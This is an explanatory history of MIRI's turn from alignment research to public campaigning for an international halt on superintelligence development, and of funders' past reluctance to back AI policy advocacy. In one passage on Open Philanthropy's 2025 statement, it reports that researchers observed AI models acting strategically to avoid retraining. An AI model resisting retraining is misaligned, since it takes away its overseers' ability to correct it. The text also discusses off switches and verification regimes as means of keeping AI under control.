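# MIRI's turn to public communication and the AI safety community's second thoughts about political restraint

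## Who held back from politics, and what they did instead

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, funders and campaigners who believe that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction, and who work to prevent one. For about two decades, most of them did research and talked mainly to other specialists. They seldom lobbied, campaigned or addressed the general public. This political restraint weakened in 2023, and in January 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field, dropped much of it. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) named "broad public communication and policy change" as its new top priority. Funders, researchers and advocates have since published differing views on how far the earlier restraint was a mistake.

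Alignment is the technical problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers intend. Superintelligence is AI that surpasses the best humans at nearly every mental task. The central fear is that somebody will build a superintelligence before anybody solves alignment, and that people will then be unable to correct it or switch it off. The Overton window is the range of policies people can propose in public without listeners dismissing them as extreme. Much of the argument about restraint is about whether a halt, meaning an internationally enforced stop to the development of more capable AI, was outside that window, and whether speaking up would have moved it.

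### The organisations

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI first aimed to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment, which remained its main concern even as its methods changed several times. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have been MIRI's leading thinkers. Between about 2006 and 2012, MIRI also put much of its effort into building communities, including the rationalists, who try to reason more accurately and gather on forums such as LessWrong.

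The rationalists overlap with effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. EA has supplied AI safety with much of its staff and money, and the largest share of the money comes from one couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. They have given away more than $5 billion through their foundation, Good Ventures, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Good Ventures has no staff and relies on Open Philanthropy, a separate organisation, to investigate causes and recommend grants. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017).

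Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. When it announced the change, it said it had worked on AI safety since 2015, seven years before ChatGPT (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Its staff expected to direct about $1 billion of Good Ventures' money to AI in 2026, according to the recruiting post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. When one funder is that large, its opinion about which work deserves support determines much of what a small field does.

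The AI companies are also part of this history, because several of them came partly out of the same circles. Scott Alexander, a widely read rationalist blogger, described the overlap in August 2022 in Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, comparing it to oil firms and environmental campaigners going to the same parties. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had written a doctoral thesis on superintelligence and was an early proponent of AI safety. OpenAI's founders spoke openly of the damage that human-level AI might do. Some of OpenAI's safety researchers then left to start Anthropic, which raised $580 million, most of it, by Alexander's account, from rationalists and effective altruists. Two of the world's biggest safety teams worked inside DeepMind and OpenAI. Alexander wrote that safety advocates, besides declining to fight the AI companies, "keep creating them and leading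 investment in them".

Shared beliefs, as well as jobs, connected AI safety researchers with AI developers. AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a reply that borrowed one of Alexander's headings, argues that both groups want a technological utopia and regard AI as the best tool for building it. Oil executives and environmentalists share nothing comparable. For many people in AI safety, then, campaigning against the companies would have meant campaigning against friends, colleagues or employers, and against a technology they hoped to see one day.

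### Four kinds of restraint

People who argue about the old approach often have different parts of it in mind. It covered four practices:

- Not lobbying: staying out of efforts to get particular laws or regulations adopted, whether by meeting legislators or by organising campaigns and protests.
- Not addressing the general public: explaining the danger to technical people and insiders, and leaving mass media alone.
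- Softening the message: telling officials less than one believes about the danger, or asking them for less than one thinks necessary.
- Funding research ahead of advocacy: paying for studies, training and expert advice before paying anyone to press for a policy.

A person can regret one kind of restraint and defend another. A funder might wish it had paid for more lobbyists and still think they should have kept quiet about extinction. MIRI's *2024 Communications Strategy*, published that May, for example, commits MIRI to addressing the public and stating its full view without softening it for the sake of diplomacy. But it rules out investing in grassroots campaigns, protests and demonstrations, on the grounds that such work did not suit MIRI's strengths and others were making progress with it.

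The best evidence on lobbying dates from 2022, before the mood changed. That December, Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, wrote in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) that strategies for actively slowing AI had "historically been dismissed and ignored" among people worried about extinction. She said her colleagues did try to avoid speeding AI up, and some were planning for coordination at a later stage, for instance when companies came to deploy dangerous systems, but she found that work explicitly aimed at slowing AI now was missing. She reported that the idea tended to make people think of sabotage or terrorism, while she meant measures such as persuading funders and researchers to stop, getting labs to agree on when to pause, restricting the supply of computing power, or going on television. She also warned that she had only "a one-person window" into a large community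 and that things might have looked different in Washington.

Alexander's account agrees with hers. He wrote on Astral Codex Ten that the question he received most often on his AI safety posts was why the movement was not agitating for regulation. He answered chiefly that pressure would slow the companies most willing to listen and hand the lead to less careful ones. He also mentioned a growing field of AI policy, including the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, but when he asked people in the field what the plan was, they told him that somebody else was probably working on it, or that it might be a secret.

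Both writers made their arguments while others still followed the policy. Later statements need more care because the people making them are judging their own record. Nobody can observe what earlier lobbying or campaigning would have done, so any claim that it would have worked or backfired is an inference.

US tax law explains a little of the reluctance to lobby, because it limits how much lobbying 501(c)(3) charities such as MIRI may do. MIRI wrote in 2024 that this status "somewhat limited" its policy programmes and that it worked closely with organisations freer to engage in advocacy. Charities may still write for newspapers, publish books and give interviews, so the limit cannot explain why so few people addressed the public.

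MIRI said its own outreach had gone mostly to "the sort of people who might do relevant technical work". In its communications strategy, MIRI wrote that many others who knew about the danger had largely kept silent over the years or talked only to other insiders, and it asked them to start by talking to their friends and families. One reason people gave Grace for not trying to slow AI was that persuasion was hopeless, because if AI professors would not accept the argument, no real fraction of humanity would.

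People in AI safety also worried about the everyday concerns a wider audience would bring, such as job losses or surveillance. They feared that taking these up would come at the expense of extinction risk and might push it out of legislation altogether, according to Transformer's 2026 article *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* did reach general readers before 2020, but hardly anyone organised a sustained effort to change public opinion.

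Softening is the hardest of the four to document because it is a gap between what people believe and what they say. MIRI's communications manager reported in the 2024 strategy that several people had advised her organisation to stay well within the Overton window and to "hoard status and credibility points". She added that many staff at more pragmatic organisations agreed with MIRI in private but gave a "watered-down version" in public. She gave no names or numbers, and she was explaining why MIRI's blunter approach filled a gap. Her account is decent evidence that such advice circulated, but weak evidence of how many people followed it. A modest request also doesn't always conceal a stronger view, since someone may ask a senator for a reporting rule because she thinks it is the best available policy.

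Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, published around the end of 2020, lists 37 grants made from 2015 to 2020. Of these, 22 were devoted almost entirely to governance, meaning the laws, norms and institutions that affect how people develop and use AI. Most of the recipients were universities, think tanks and individual scholars, and the list also includes scholarships and the careers adviser 80,000 Hours. OpenAI received a grant in 2017. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that does campaign, received one in 2016, and the Future of Life Institute, which would organise the best-known open letter of 2023, received four.

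The post opens with a story that shows the kind of influence the funder had in mind. In 1991 the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on the nuclear weapons of the disintegrating Soviet Union. Ash Carter and his co-authors presented the findings to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar at a meeting that Carnegie's president had arranged. Carter then helped draft the Nunn-Lugar Act, and by 2013 the programme it created had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. The legislation came after research and a private briefing, without a mass campaign. Open Philanthropy offered the case only as an example of how much technology policy can achieve, and said it was not urging arms control for AI.

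It was open to advocacy in principle. Its stated priorities included "research and advocacy" for goals it had come to think would help, such as better ways to assure that advanced systems are safe. It had few such goals because it could not tell whether measures like tighter regulation would reduce the danger or increase it.

### From ChatGPT to the extinction statement

Four events within six months brought the danger of AI into ordinary news and politics.

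- 30 November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone with an internet connection could try. Until then few people outside the industry had used a capable language model.
- 29 March 2023: the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, made public an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. If the labs would not act quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The text of Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) bears the date 22 March, but Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter pleading for safer* (2023) puts the signing a week later. Early signatories included Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the total eventually passed 31,000.
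- 29 March 2023: Yudkowsky answered the letter in *TIME* magazine. He had not signed it, and Business Insider reported his view that it did not go far enough. Yudkowsky (2023), in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs with no exception for governments or militaries. He wanted states to track every specialised AI chip sold and to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.
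- 30 May 2023: the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories listed in Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei) and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed.

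The three public appeals asked for very different things. The March letter sought a months-long pause, while Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite ban. The May statement proposed no policy, which made it easier for company heads to sign. Its organisers wanted to make the subject easier to discuss. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes their preamble, in which they wrote that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks.

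Those signatures weakened one reason for keeping quiet. Alexander had argued on Astral Codex Ten the year before that if safety researchers were hostile towards the companies, they might lose access to the latest models and their good name among other AI researchers. After 30 May 2023 nobody could easily call the word "extinction" hostile in itself, since the chief executives of three of the companies had signed a statement that used it. The statement gave no such protection to advocates who demanded that the companies stop their work.

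Within the community, too, slowing AI has become "a far more popular position" since Grace's essay, according to *The AGI Awakeness valley of doom*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum. That is one writer's impression, and the post does not separate the essay's influence from that of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released three weeks before the essay.

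## MIRI's reasons for turning from research to public warning

After the release of ChatGPT, MIRI moved further towards public campaigning than most of the AI safety community. It had changed direction several times before. This change began in 2020, when its leaders lost faith in their research, and they took about three years to settle on an alternative.

### From building AI to warning about it

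MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, says it began by trying to speed up AI. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a scholarly history of the field, describes the institute's mission more favorably, as building safe advanced AI, and adds that the institute was aware of the risks. On either account, Yudkowsky set out to build advanced AI, and he now wants governments to halt its development.

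After the institute turned to alignment, Yudkowsky wrote a long series of blog posts on reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI, and LessWrong grew out of them. The institute also co-founded the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference on AI, robotics and other technologies. The posts were public, but the aim was to create a community and a field of research.

In 2013 the institute took its present name and turned to mathematics. Its Agent Foundations programme studied theoretical questions, such as how an idealised reasoner would form beliefs and make decisions. MIRI ran workshops for outside researchers and paid for groups in other countries to run their own. In 2017 its leaders saw how quickly AI was attracting money and producing results, and began to worry that smarter-than-human systems might come fairly soon. They added a second, engineering-heavy programme, which became MIRI's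 main focus and remained so until 2020.

For a time, MIRI kept some of this work secret, even from specialists. Duncan Sabien, an employee who answered questions about MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, confirmed that the institute had made its research "closed-by-default" years earlier because it feared speeding up progress towards superintelligence.

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the engineering programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. Sabien, speaking for himself, described a research push that he dated to 2020 and 2021, probably the end of the same programme. He called it "absolutely the right bet", though he said it had produced essentially nothing.

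MIRI's leaders spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, talking to other alignment researchers and writing up their views, with bleak results. Late in 2021 Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim" and said he could see no "way out through hard work alone". He published this for people who already followed the subject. MIRI's leaders therefore showed restraint by speaking to a small audience, never by softening their frightening message.

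### The argument of January 2024

Malo Bourgon, previously the chief operating officer, became chief executive in late 2023 and gave a four-step argument for the new strategy in MIRI's January 2024 update.

1. Nobody is likely to solve alignment in time. MIRI's own work had produced little, its leaders thought most of the field was working on topics beside the main difficulty, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of the staff more than they expected.
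2. The public and policymakers had taken warnings about extinction better than MIRI expected.
3. Governments were therefore more likely than before to agree to stop the race, although public opinion would have to move further first.
4. So MIRI should put policy first, use communication to support it, and expect research to come behind both.

On the first step, Bourgon reported an autumn 2023 poll in which most of MIRI's researchers estimated when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches people across most mental tasks, would arrive. The majority said in less than ten years. The median was nine years and the mean was 14.6, pulled up by one researcher who said 52. The poll records what MIRI's staff believed, and people who expect AI soon are more likely to work there. The claim also required that alignment research would take longer than that, which was a judgement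 about the field's progress, and Bourgon offered no measurement of that progress.

Some readers attacked that judgement. One LessWrong commenter estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever formed original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence of how hard the problem was. The commenter compared them to the physicists who spent decades looking for the ether because they shared a mistaken idea of absolute rest, until Einstein dropped it and made fast progress. Another commenter worried that if MIRI staked everything on alignment being hard and researchers then seemed to make progress, real or not, nobody would listen to its other warnings. In a reply, someone who was evidently a member of MIRI's staff conceded that without the first step of the argument, they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention".

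The evidence for the second step came from 2023. Yudkowsky's February interview on the podcast *Bankless* was received better than MIRI expected, and his *TIME* article the next month was the magazine's most visited web page for a week. Harlan Stewart, who writes MIRI's newsletter, added that the article led to some worried questions at a White House press briefing. In December Bourgon attended a US Senate forum on AI risk as one of sixteen people invited by Senator Chuck Schumer and three colleagues. Schumer opened by asking participants for their "p(doom)", the community's slang for the probability of catastrophe, while senators and their staff took notes. Bourgon wrote that MIRI would not have predicted this at the start of the year.

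These are signs of attention, not necessarily agreement. A reader who clicks on an article about destroying data centres may think it absurd, and a senator who asks for a probability hasn't committed to anything. But MIRI had expected to be ignored or laughed at, and the attention is some evidence that this was too pessimistic.

Bourgon's written testimony shows that MIRI was willing to propose modest measures, provided it could state its full view beside them. Bourgon (2023), in *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, told the senators that human extinction was the most likely result of building smarter-than-human AI before solving alignment, and that solving it might take several generations. He asked for a new office with power to license frontier AI development, compulsory tests for dangerous capabilities, a register of advanced chips, and more money to enforce export controls. Alongside these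 fairly ordinary requests, he made the extraordinary proposal of an international coalition whose members would not build smarter-than-human AI until scientists agreed it was safe. Under the plan, states would confine frontier hardware to a few monitored sites, with no exceptions for governments or militaries.

Bourgon wrote that such efforts "seem very unlikely to save us" but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to. Because this claim compares options, the absence of a halt so far cannot refute it. A critic would have to show that MIRI's time would have done more good elsewhere. Bourgon also saw a smaller benefit in proposing a halt even if officials rejected it now, because a serious but survivable AI disaster might change their minds later, and they would then have earlier proposals to build on.

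### A dissent in the footnotes

One senior colleague, Lisa Thiergart, disagreed, and Bourgon printed her objection in a footnote signed only "Lisa". He also thanked her for comments on the post. According to Stewart, she was a new senior hire who managed MIRI's research.

Thiergart accepted a push on policy and communication in the short term, but thought research was MIRI's comparative advantage in the longer term and wanted to hire more people for empirical work. She thought the arguments most lacking were technical ones, preferably backed by experiments, for government science advisers, regulators and decision-makers in the laboratories. MIRI was instead offering the public philosophical arguments. She expected more from influencing the laboratories and building an academic consensus than from "substantial regulatory success" within one to three years. She also wanted work on safety standards,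 especially on how regulators could use measurements to decide whether a system was safe.

MIRI partly took her advice. In April 2024 Stewart announced a technical governance team, whose tasks included the standards work she had called for. The team then consisted of Thiergart and Peter Barnett and aimed to grow to five to eight people by the end of the year.

Older lines of research fared worse. In June 2024 MIRI reported that its leadership and the Agent Foundations team were parting ways, which surprised readers of the newsletter. One asked why an organisation seeking a pause would stop sponsoring the research the pause was supposed to make time for, and whether an organisation calling for an indefinite ban on research into machine intelligence needed a new name. Bourgon's update partly answers the first question. Yudkowsky and Soares believed that people should not attempt alignment at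 their present level of ability. They wanted humanity to use the pause to enhance human intelligence, for instance by copying minds onto computers, and to leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. Other staff had more hope for present-day research.

### Duleba's communications strategy

In May 2024, Gretta Duleba, MIRI's communications manager, published its plan for reaching the public. The plan's objective is to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Like Bourgon, Duleba added that never building smarter-than-human AI would be a tragedy, and that MIRI wanted humanity to wait until it knew how to build it safely.

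She expected politicians, who build coalitions by trading concessions, to weaken any law meant to prevent extinction until it was useless. She thought they would pass a strong enough law only if they themselves understood that without it everyone would die, "including their children". Moving the Overton window a little would not achieve that, so she wrote that MIRI wanted to "shatter it".

Duleba named three audiences: first, policymakers and their staff; second, the people who advise them, especially those with a national security background who were used to thinking carefully about risk; and third, the general public, because elected officials want to please voters. She did not expect to persuade a large majority of recognised AI experts and did not think MIRI needed to. She and Thiergart differed most on this point, since Thiergart hoped for a research consensus on the risks. Duleba still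 wanted to keep talking to highly technical readers, who were MIRI's most committed supporters and best able to catch its errors.

Several people had urged her to be more diplomatic, and she gave three reasons for refusing. Many organisations were already taking the pragmatic approach, which left nobody taking the candid one. Audiences were numb to ordinary political talk and could tell when somebody was manipulating them. And MIRI was asking for so much that only the full message could motivate people to do it.

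The first and third reasons are hard to reconcile. If MIRI is filling a gap, its approach complements the useful work of the pragmatic organisations, but if only the blunt message can succeed, those organisations are wasting effort or getting in the way. Duleba did not choose between these readings. She admitted that bluntness might lose MIRI invitations in the short term and that MIRI had probably made some miscalculations, but she thought a reputation for straight talking would be worth more in the end. She offered no evidence about how audiences respond to the two styles.

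Duleba sorted MIRI's output into "rock", material such as websites, articles and books that should stay useful for years, and "wave", material such as interviews and social media posts that reacts to the news. Someone might hear of MIRI on a talk show, look up its website, and follow it on social media. When Duleba mapped this cycle, she found work to do at nearly every stage and decided to begin with the rock: a new website for newcomers, a detailed online reference, and a short book for general readers. The book became *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025.

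While arguing for a halt, MIRI also made a smaller request, that governments and laboratories install an off switch. This meant the controls over computing hardware and the decision procedures they would need to stop dangerous development if they later chose to. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* extends this to planning who would give the orders. Because the off switch could also help in lesser AI accidents, MIRI hoped it would find wider support in the near term than a halt. It also warned that the switch would save lives only if someone used it in time.

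Duleba ruled out two activities besides protests. MIRI would not build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, since others were doing so and the abilities that worried it most could not be shown until it was too late. It also would not try to make Yudkowsky more famous, because his time and energy were already a bottleneck and she wanted to find another spokesperson. MIRI only partly followed the second rule. Its largest project of the next year was a book with his name on the cover, but by mid-2026 Soares and Bourgon were doing many of the interviews and debates.

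### Why the first year produced so little

At the start of 2024 the communications team had two members, Duleba and Rob Bensinger, who had done most of this work alone since 2014. The team hired Stewart in February and two writers, Joe Rogero and Mitchell Howe, in late April. In *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*, Howe admitted that some of the team were disappointed by how little they had published. A reader of the institute's end-of-year appeal asked why it contained so few details of what MIRI had done, and an employee replied that much of the year's energy had gone into "revving up". MIRI had about two years of reserves, so money was not the obstacle.

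The staff agreed that AI was dangerous and that the world needed a halt, but they disagreed about how to talk to people. Senior figures had spent years arguing with clever specialists and knew the many ways such people could misread an argument. The new writers had taught difficult ideas to ordinary audiences, who get lost in technical detail. Each group doubted that the other's approach would work, and by spring Duleba had concluded that the split was a major obstacle to finishing anything. She talked at length with people who knew varying amounts about AI to find out where they stopped following the arguments, and Rogero tried services for testing messages quickly.

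High standards also slowed the writing. Howe, who had taught high school English for nineteen years, wrote that "our bar is so high we struggle to get over it". *Communications in Hard Mode* (2024) lists the rules he now worked under. Writers could not use arguments they knew to be weak, repeat claims they had merely heard, seek applause, or show any party loyalty. They also could not exaggerate MIRI's demands as a bargaining tactic. If MIRI asked for a halt that might last decades, it had to mean exactly that. Howe found that lively prose was a problem too, because readers used to advertising might suspect a sales pitch and look for hidden motives.

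In 2023 journalists wanted more interviews, especially with Yudkowsky, than MIRI could give. By Howe's account that demand fell in 2024, and because of the delay, the institute was hiring and training its team just as the first wave of interest passed. The new website, planned for 2024, launched early in 2025. Duleba stepped back from managing the team at the end of 2024 to work with Yudkowsky, and Sabien took over some of her duties. Howe promised that in 2025 the team would err toward publishing things before it was fully satisfied with them.

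### The work up to late 2026

The technical governance team worked on how countries could check that others were obeying, a practical problem for both the halt and the off switch. Stewart had first described a broader set of tasks. The team would look for weaknesses in responsible scaling policies, under which AI companies promise stricter precautions as their models grow more capable, and answer requests for comment from American, European and United Nations bodies. In 2025 the team published a research agenda centred on the off switch.

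MIRI's *Summary: AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2026) describes four possible futures that the team compared. In one, countries build an off switch together and may go on to halt AI development. In another, the United States races to build superintelligence through a national project, and in a third, the government regulates lightly. The team concluded that only a halt avoided an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. MIRI's leaders had already believed this before the team existed, so the comparison is better read as a detailed account of their position than as an independent test of it.

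MIRI's draft treaty, published in November 2025, is more useful to somebody who doubts that a halt is possible. The full report is over fifty pages long, according to MIRI's *Summary: An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. States would ban research that leads towards superintelligence and research that would make the ban harder to check. MIRI's related work on verification deals with where AI chips are, how their owners use them and what the AI systems are doing. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) judged the plan technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, in the version that appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They warned that advances in AI could weaken the plan and acknowledged that the political will did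 not exist.

That last admission fits Thiergart's prediction that regulation would not come quickly. It does not show that she was right about the alternative, since nobody knows what the same staff would have achieved by trying to win over the laboratories.

By mid-2026 the communications team was no longer short of output. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) introduced a news service that publishes seven days a week and covers jobs, robots, privacy and low-quality AI content as well as extinction. MIRI hoped the everyday subjects would bring in readers who had never thought about extinction, though many people in AI safety had feared that such subjects would crowd it out. MIRI had also published an article in *The Hill*, a Washington newspaper, calling on the US government to lead a halt, and its governance team had six papers due at a machine learning conference workshop.

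The line against protests had softened a little. The same announcement gave the time and place of a march in San Francisco and told readers how to register, though publicising a march takes much less effort than organising one. It also quoted Anthropic's statement that month that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", an option close to the off switch. MIRI took the statement as a reason for supporters to contact their representatives and ask for the halt itself.

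In November 2026 MIRI began an advertising campaign with a partner called Don't Panic, planned for cinemas and for outdoor sites in New York. In *rcc's Shortform*, the LessWrong user rcc (2026) was glad MIRI was spending money on this but doubted that the film would persuade newcomers. rcc complained that it never defined superintelligence and that it appealed to viewers' feelings about extinction without explaining why AI would cause it. Another reader thought the advertisement was fine because many people already distrusted AI companies. The team had a similar disagreement two years earlier about how much explanation an ordinary audience needs.

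### Does MIRI regret waiting?

MIRI is frank about some failures. It says that its research went too slowly, and it writes on its website that "our efforts failed to prevent the current emergency". Bourgon conceded that the institute had misjudged how people would respond. But MIRI does not say in the January 2024 update, Duleba's strategy or Howe's review of 2024 that it should have gone to the public sooner.

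More recently, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026), Yudkowsky and Soares, with Sabien, set out to recap the year since the book, consider how well the book had aged and ask what to do next. Later in 2026 MIRI published a policy statement by Aaron Scher, a member of the governance team, endorsed by Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky. It opens by claiming that MIRI has been warning about extinction "for over two decades" and that the policy world learned of the danger only recently. That is accurate, but for most of those years the warnings went mainly to people who might do technical research.

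Bourgon's account supports two explanations for the friendly reception of 2023. One is that ChatGPT had made powerful AI easy to imagine and famous scientists had spoken up, so people listened to arguments they would have dismissed in 2015. If so, MIRI lost little by staying quiet until then. The other is that MIRI had been wrong about people. Bourgon noted that many non-specialists had reacted sensibly when they first heard about the danger. If they would always have done so, MIRI wasted years in which it could have been talking to them. All his evidence about the reception comes from after ChatGPT's release, so it cannot settle which explanation is right.

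He did explain the old order of priorities by saying that a worldwide ban was so obviously hard to pass and enforce that, until recently, MIRI had much more hope in a technical solution, despite the lack of progress. This is a reasonable defence of the years before 2020, when its leaders still believed in their research. It is a much weaker defence of 2021 and 2022. By then they had given up on the main programme and were describing the danger in stark terms to their own circle, and they had little left to protect by keeping quiet elsewhere. The *TIME* article, which Stewart says began the new wave of public outreach, came more than two years after Soares wrote that the research had largely failed.

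## What the main funders concede and what they defend

MIRI had enough money in reserve to choose when to address the public. Much of the rest of the field depended on Open Philanthropy, whose grantmakers had a different reason for restraint. They doubted that anyone knew which policies would help. They have since become more willing to support policy work and admit they were slow in several areas, but their clearest regret is about technical research.

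### Uncertainty about the effects of regulation

Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, explained the doubt in the 2020 post that began with the Nunn-Lugar story. He wrote that tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might backfire by favouring countries with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperating. He was just as unsure whether faster AI progress would help, since it might bring economic growth and make politics less zero-sum, or it might leave too little time to prepare. He used the term "sign uncertainty" for not knowing whether achieving a goal would do good or harm.

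In a footnote to the Open Philanthropy post, he worked out what this does to the value of a $1 million grant:

- Suppose a grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of doing nothing. Its expected value is 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000.
- Suppose another grant has the same 40% chance of producing 100 units, a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, and a 40% chance of doing nothing. Its expected value is only 20 units, or one for every $50,000.

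The risky grant is twice as likely to do great good as great harm, but the chance of harm halves its expected value. Open Philanthropy wanted a minimum amount of good per dollar, so it could reject such a grant even if it expected the grant to do more good than harm. Muehlhauser said he ran into this problem more often in AI governance than in some of the funder's other areas, including technical alignment work.

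How much the possible harm of regulation matters depends partly on how likely catastrophe already seems. For someone who puts the chance at 95%, a misguided law can raise it by at most five percentage points and a good one could lower it by far more, while someone who puts it at 10% has more to lose. MIRI's leaders expect catastrophe by default, which helps explain why the possible harm troubled them less.

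Muehlhauser later wrote that, going by his own reasoning, he has thought since 2010 that superintelligence built under anything close to current conditions would probably kill or disempower everyone. He becomes more agnostic when he also gives weight to what other informed people think. He says he and Yudkowsky differ mainly over how confident anyone can be about technology that nobody yet understands.

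Muehlhauser (2021), speaking for himself in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, gave fellow effective altruists a franker account of the difficulties. His intended readers shared his longtermism, the view that the distant future should weigh heavily in present decisions. He estimated that only a few thousand people would call themselves primarily longtermist, and few of those had the skills for AI governance. Open Philanthropy could have paid other people to pursue useful goals, but it didn't know which goals were useful, and it was hard to turn that question into research projects for people who didn't share its concern with the far future.

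Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced colleagues. They agreed on very little, even on whether slower AI progress would make an existential catastrophe less likely, and he thought there might be less agreement than a few years earlier. He also wrote that since about 2015 Open Philanthropy had struggled to find enough good grants to spend its money as quickly as it wanted.

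He advised people to gain experience and credibility in governments or companies so that they would be ready to act once the right policies became clearer. He imagined an "AI crunch time" in which officials in the United States and China, the leading technology firms and perhaps some chip makers would make the most important decisions. If it came before 2100, he thought it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060. Scholarships, fellowships and career advice fit this plan well because they prepare people to be useful under many policies.

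The plan suited the later dates better than the earlier ones, because someone who began a government career in 2021 would still have been fairly junior in 2025. The research half of the plan was also in trouble. Muehlhauser reported that several people, including himself, had tried for years to work out which goals to pursue, and it was not clear that they knew much more than when they started. A funder that waits for this research before supporting particular policies could wait a very long time.

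Open Philanthropy did fund advocacy on some issues. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, writes in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that in the early and mid-2010s many academics believed zoning rules made housing more expensive, but almost nobody was pressing policymakers to change them. Berger, then a programme officer, made a few small grants to groups campaigning for more homes, and these were enough to make Open Philanthropy the young movement's biggest funder. It also backed the campaign for Proposition 12, a California ballot measure on farm animal welfare, and later helped pay for the law's defence in court.

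The funder thought it knew which change would help in housing and that the cause lacked campaigners, but it had no such confidence about AI. This contrast makes Muehlhauser's explanation more believable, because an organisation that simply disliked politics would have stayed out of housing too.

### Support for policy work after 2022

In 2023 Muehlhauser published tentative policy proposals. The funder also began to pay for some advocacy. Around the end of that year, a staff member writing in a personal capacity named two recipients, the think tank Institute for Progress and the policy writer Sam Hammond. Both had a record of explaining policy ideas to the people who needed to hear them.

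The same staff member admired some of the more public efforts. In Europe, controversial steps by the Future of Life Institute, such as the pause letter, had got people talking and made policymakers more willing to listen to another group, The Future Society. The staff member also praised the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that has since closed, but had mixed feelings about PauseAI, which organises protests, because calling for a pause might appeal to voters but put off the experts whom policymakers consult. The staff member added that Open Philanthropy would not necessarily fund everything its employees liked, because its standard for grants was higher and it was sometimes the wrong funder.

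In 2025, Berger and Open Philanthropy's president, Emily Oehlsen, gave the organisation's official account in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*. They quoted Muehlhauser's questions from 2020 and defended the early focus on research and training. They added that the organisation had deliberately supported people who disagreed with one another about the risks and the remedies.

They then took a position that Muehlhauser had not been ready to take in 2020, writing that governments had many policy levers that they "can and should use right now" to reduce catastrophic risks. Their examples of work they valued included proposals to make large developers adopt safety and security practices, such as California's bill SB 53 and the bipartisan Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. They also wanted the public to understand where AI was heading, and valued good journalism about it. They noted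 that they had funded only some of the work they listed, so the lists are better evidence of their opinions than of their spending.

Berger and Oehlsen gave several reasons for this greater confidence. AI had advanced quickly, the heads of leading companies had publicly acknowledged the danger, and researchers had begun to observe some of the behaviour theorists had predicted, such as models acting strategically to avoid retraining. Uncertainty remained, and they proposed to try different approaches and adjust as they learned.

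Little of this brings them closer to MIRI's main demand. Berger and Oehlsen still thought AI would most likely turn out well, and they considered it very important for democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian countries in AI. They were sceptical of regulation that did little about the worst risks, and they did not list a halt among their measures. They revised the view that policy was too uncertain to push for, but the policies they came to support were moderate.

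Muehlhauser has gone further on public speech, writing that people who believe superintelligence would kill everyone should make their case "loudly and repeatedly", because a lack of political will had become the greatest barrier to reducing the risk. But he also thought public argument was only a small part of the work, and that most concrete progress so far had come from people working out of public view.

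### What the funder admits

Open Philanthropy's staff have made several admissions, and readers can easily take them for a general apology. Each was about something fairly specific.

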